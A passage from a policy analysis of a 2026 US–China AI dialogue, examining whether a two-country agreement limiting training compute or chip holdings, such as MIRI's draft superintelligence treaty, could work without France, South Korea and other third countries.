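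The White House and Beijing published slightly different texts, both of which appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing promised it "in November 2026". These differences don't matter much for a dialogue, but they would in a treaty, because a party could argue that an ordinary model was not "super intelligence" and so was exempt.

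The incident channel has no public rules yet. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), who would staff the channel, or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

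Bessent wants each side to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. That leaves a gap when a model is hosted abroad. If someone used GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Mistral AI offers on its servers, to attack a power grid, Mistral would have the records of what happened, and the French government could demand them. China would have to warn Washington but might not know about the attack.

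It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. On 8 October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson gave no date and referred a reporter to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn, 2026, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 24 November, Abiri still treated what to discuss next as an open question in a column for the Chinese business publication Caixin (Abiri, 2026, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*). The column's caption gave November as the date of the next session.

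At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). Xi also said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

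Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither, so the safest reading is that the leaders reached an understanding about military use but agreed to nothing that binds developers. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

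### How does coverage depend on what the agreement limits?

The next table compares four things an agreement could limit. For each, it lists the third-country developers that would fall under the limit but that neither government could order to comply. It treats Google DeepMind as American.

| What the agreement limits | Third-country developers already within it | Who could join them by 2028 |
|---|---|---|
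| Named frontier developers | none | Mistral AI, the winner of South Korea's frontier project |
| Training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | none known | Mistral AI, South Korea's project, a Gulf developer such as HUMAIN |
| Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Mistral AI, Upstage, Technology Innovation Institute; probably Motif, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Cohere and the Institute of Foundation Models | almost any developer with a few hundred modern chips |
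| Holdings of more than 16 H100-equivalents | all of the above, plus owners such as Deutsche Telekom, SoftBank, Naver and E2E Networks | most companies and universities that buy their own AI servers |

**Named developers.** The two governments could list the companies they want to bind. Based on the October scores, their list could include every developer within 35 points of the best model except Mistral. It could include 17 of all 20 scored developers (85%), but that share is probably too high because the 20 include no South Korean companies. Adding the four teams from South Korea's national contest would lower it to 17 of 24 (71%).

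A list based on months behind the frontier would look different, because Mistral Large 4 and Motif 3 were both probably within 12 months of the frontier when they came out. An agreement meant to cover every frontier-adjacent developer would therefore need France and South Korea, or at least the cooperation of one company in each. Lists also go out of date; a year ago, Motif had no model near the top of any ranking.

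If an agreement limited only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, no known run in a third country would exceed the limit. But the agreement would miss much of the frontier, including most of Anthropic's 2026 models and probably GPT-5. Even if both governments enforced it perfectly, most of their own leading developers could continue.

A fixed limit also weakens every year. MIRI's Technical Governance Team estimated that the computing power needed to match an older model falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. At that rate, a year from now a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using only 2 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Upstage has already done a training run of about that size.

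The gap becomes large for **runs above 10²⁴ FLOP**. By the estimates given earlier, Mistral Large 2 and Upstage's Solar Open 2 were both well above this limit. Falcon 180B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, almost certainly passed it too. It would have done so after about 0.9 trillion tokens of training text, and Meta used more than twice that for Llama 2, a much smaller model.

The other entries in that row are less certain because their developers have published less. But at 40% of their top speed, the 753 B200s promised to each team in South Korea's national contest could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 days. E2E Networks in India, which has 1,024 chips of the same generation, could do it in less than two weeks.

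**Chip holdings.** A count based on chip holdings includes owners that have never trained a large model and may never want to. The US and Chinese governments could still reach roughly 92% to 97% of the world's AI computing power between them, because it is either on their territory or operated abroad by one of their companies.

The remaining 3% to 8% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents amounts to 600,000 to 1.6 million. Even the lower figure would be enough for about 19 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each, if the owners could bring the chips together. But the chips are spread across many countries and already in use for other work.

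### What would a strict agreement look like?

The most detailed proposal for a strict limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They use "superintelligence" in its older sense of AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect developers to build such a system before anyone knows how to make it safe, and want governments to prevent that, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet.

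Under the draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but could do smaller runs freely. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two eight-chip servers.

The governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, to check whether their owners were running existing models or training new ones. Members would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, because better methods could otherwise offset the limit on computing power.

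The agreement would depend heavily on that research ban. If training efficiency improved 60-fold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP a year from now could match a model that takes 6 × 10²⁵ today, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because they expect methods to improve before any agreement takes effect. They note that DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴) are only slightly above it.

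The limit of 16 chips fits reasonably well with the ban on large runs. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10²², so a small hidden site could do a run that is supposed to require approval. Twenty such sites, linked over the internet, could in principle reach 10²⁴ in three months. Slow connections would make that harder, but probably not impossible.

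The draft would do less to prevent misuse of models that people have already downloaded. Someone could run one or two copies of GLM-5.2 within the 16-chip limit, but could not run the larger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### How long would a pause last without other countries?

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must extend to every country. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone "might buy around six months" before a Chinese company caught up. A US–China pause without global enforcement would fail when the next developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years".

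The six-month figure is close to the measured lag, which was four to six months for Kimi K3 and has averaged about seven months for Chinese models since mid-2024. These lags are backward-looking, but the forward-looking lag matters more during a pause, and scaling01 projected it to be about 11 months for Mythos Preview.

The pause could also last longer because American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and because Chinese developers would have no new American models to distill. Six months to a year seems more realistic than six months, though one well-timed Chinese release could shorten it.

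The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough calculation for third countries. The next table takes three estimates of how far the best third-country model is behind and divides the gap by either Mistral's average progress from 2024 to April 2026 (8.5 points a year) or the frontier's recent progress (14 points a year). Mistral Large 4 has no direct score, so the table converts its lag into points at 14/12 of a point per month.

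| Starting point | Points behind | Time to catch up at 8.5 points a year | Time to catch up at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | 19 | 27 months | 16 months |
| Mistral Large 4, if it was 12 months behind | 14 | 20 months | 12 months |
| Mistral Large 4, if it was 8 months behind | 9 | 13 months | 8 months |

The estimate of "a couple of years" fitted the evidence well in April 2026, but one to two years now looks like a better guess, at least for matching the best public models. The available chips also support the shorter estimate. Mistral could attempt a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027, and South Korea's project could produce its first model in late 2027 or 2028.

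However, a pause would change how fast third-country developers improve. They have benefited from Chinese open models, American tools and a steady supply of Nvidia chips. If the two governments cut off all three, even 8.5 points a year might be too high an estimate. If the governments stopped their own companies but cut off none of the three, investors and researchers might move to the developers still building, and the pace could rise.

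A French or South Korean company that matched the frozen frontier would not be immediately dangerous, because American and Chinese companies would already have built a model as capable. The agreement would start to fail when that company went further, or when the US and Chinese governments decided that waiting had become too risky. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence.

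### The case that two parties are enough

The simplest argument for a US–China agreement is that the two governments can give orders to every company with a near-frontier model and to the owners of most of the AI chips. If they stopped those companies, AI progress at the frontier would stop for a while, whatever France or South Korea did.

The United States and China also have influence over other countries. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition including both could attract nearly all other states. It could offer them security and access to computing power for permitted uses, and threaten sanctions if they refused to join. As a last resort, it could suppress AI development in a country that stayed outside.

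The threat is credible because AI projects abroad rely heavily on American-designed chips. A joint agreement would have an advantage over American export controls alone, because China would also refuse to supply a government that lost access to Nvidia and might otherwise turn to Huawei.

The United States already restricts who can use advanced chips in third countries. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to these chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, AsiaOne reports. A data centre in Malaysia may therefore have to turn away a Chinese customer. An agreement could use similar rules to stop prohibited training runs.

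One reply is that a supplier's leverage applies mainly to future chips. Washington could block further chip sales to Mistral and make repairs difficult, but it could not shut down the Bruno site without French help.

The two governments are also not using their influence together. In mid-November, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. Spokesperson Mao Ning answered that countries should not divide AI along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles (Jiemian, 2026, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理*). Each government currently uses its partners to strengthen its position against the other, but an agreement would require the two to jointly pressure those same partners.

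The American government also objects to the international oversight that a strict agreement would need. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Giving inspectors permanent access to data centres around the world would probably require something that Kratsios would call global governance.

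### The case that two parties are not enough

A US–China agreement would not reach people who already hold open weights. Downloaded models normally fall further behind the frontier every month, but during a halt in development that gap would stop growing.

Holders could also improve their copies, as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. An agreement would therefore have to specify whether the compute used to train the original model counts towards a newcomer's limit. If it doesn't, a newcomer could start from a strong Chinese model and add up to 10²⁴ FLOP of its own.

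The reply is that training a copied model further also requires chips, so limits on chips would constrain the largest training efforts. They would do much less against misuse.

National AI programmes are a more serious problem, because governments run them for reasons that an agreement could strengthen. South Korea's frontier project exists partly because President Lee Jae-myung does not want to depend on an American model. If the United States and China froze AI development together, Lee would have more reason to worry about dependence. A smaller country might also see the freeze as its only chance to take the lead.

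South Korea has not yet received most of the Nvidia chips for its frontier project, and Washington could delay them while the two countries negotiated. South Korea also relies on the United States for its defence, so it would probably join a serious agreement if the terms were acceptable. France would be harder to persuade because it has its own nuclear deterrent and a company with chips already running.

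Companies and researchers could also move. An American developer facing a ban might transfer its research to London or Riyadh, but it would still be subject to American law. But if Google obeyed an order to stop, DeepMind's staff in London could resign and join a British start-up that Washington had no direct power over.

Researchers who left Google would lose access to its chips and model weights, which would set them back at least a year. They could still take their knowledge of methods, which leading companies keep secret for good reason. Scher and colleagues propose enforcing limits on research through visa bans, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. These measures depend on the cooperation of the country where the researchers live, so they would be hard to use in London if Britain were not part of the agreement.

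HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia is the largest potential destination. Most of the chips it has planned or announced have not yet arrived, so the United States can, and should, attach conditions to their use before it approves their export.

The United States and China seem to be enough to start an agreement and sustain it for perhaps a year, if it binds the leading developers and very large training runs. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP or a count of chips would also need at least France, South Korea, Britain, Canada, Japan, India and the Gulf states, plus any country where researchers might go next.

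### What do third countries want?

Some governments, such as South Korea's, want AI that nobody else can take away. Others, such as Kenya's and Nigeria's, are drafting strict rules for foreign models.

Joining the talks would give these governments some say over rules that affect them, but only the United States and China take part. China has been more open than the United States to a wider forum. Asked whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that more countries should be heard because the harm from AI would fall on whole societies. China also has its own interest in promoting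 a UN forum, which would dilute American influence.

In the MIRI draft, other countries could join the agreement but would have little power at first. The United States and China would be the initial members of the Executive Council that governs it. The council could later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". Taiwan would qualify because its factories package almost all advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands might too, since it is where ASML makes the machines that print the chips. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly.

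Countries such as South Korea would give up their own large models in return for access to computing power and existing AI, on terms that two other governments could change. That may be efficient, but they would have to accept the dependence they are spending money to escape.

How much other countries would object depends on the limit. South Korea could accept a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP without giving up much, because vice minister Ryu Je-myeong's goal of coming close to the best Chinese models may not require larger training runs. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would end its national project. France would face the same choice over Mistral, whose 2024 model already used 20 times that much compute.
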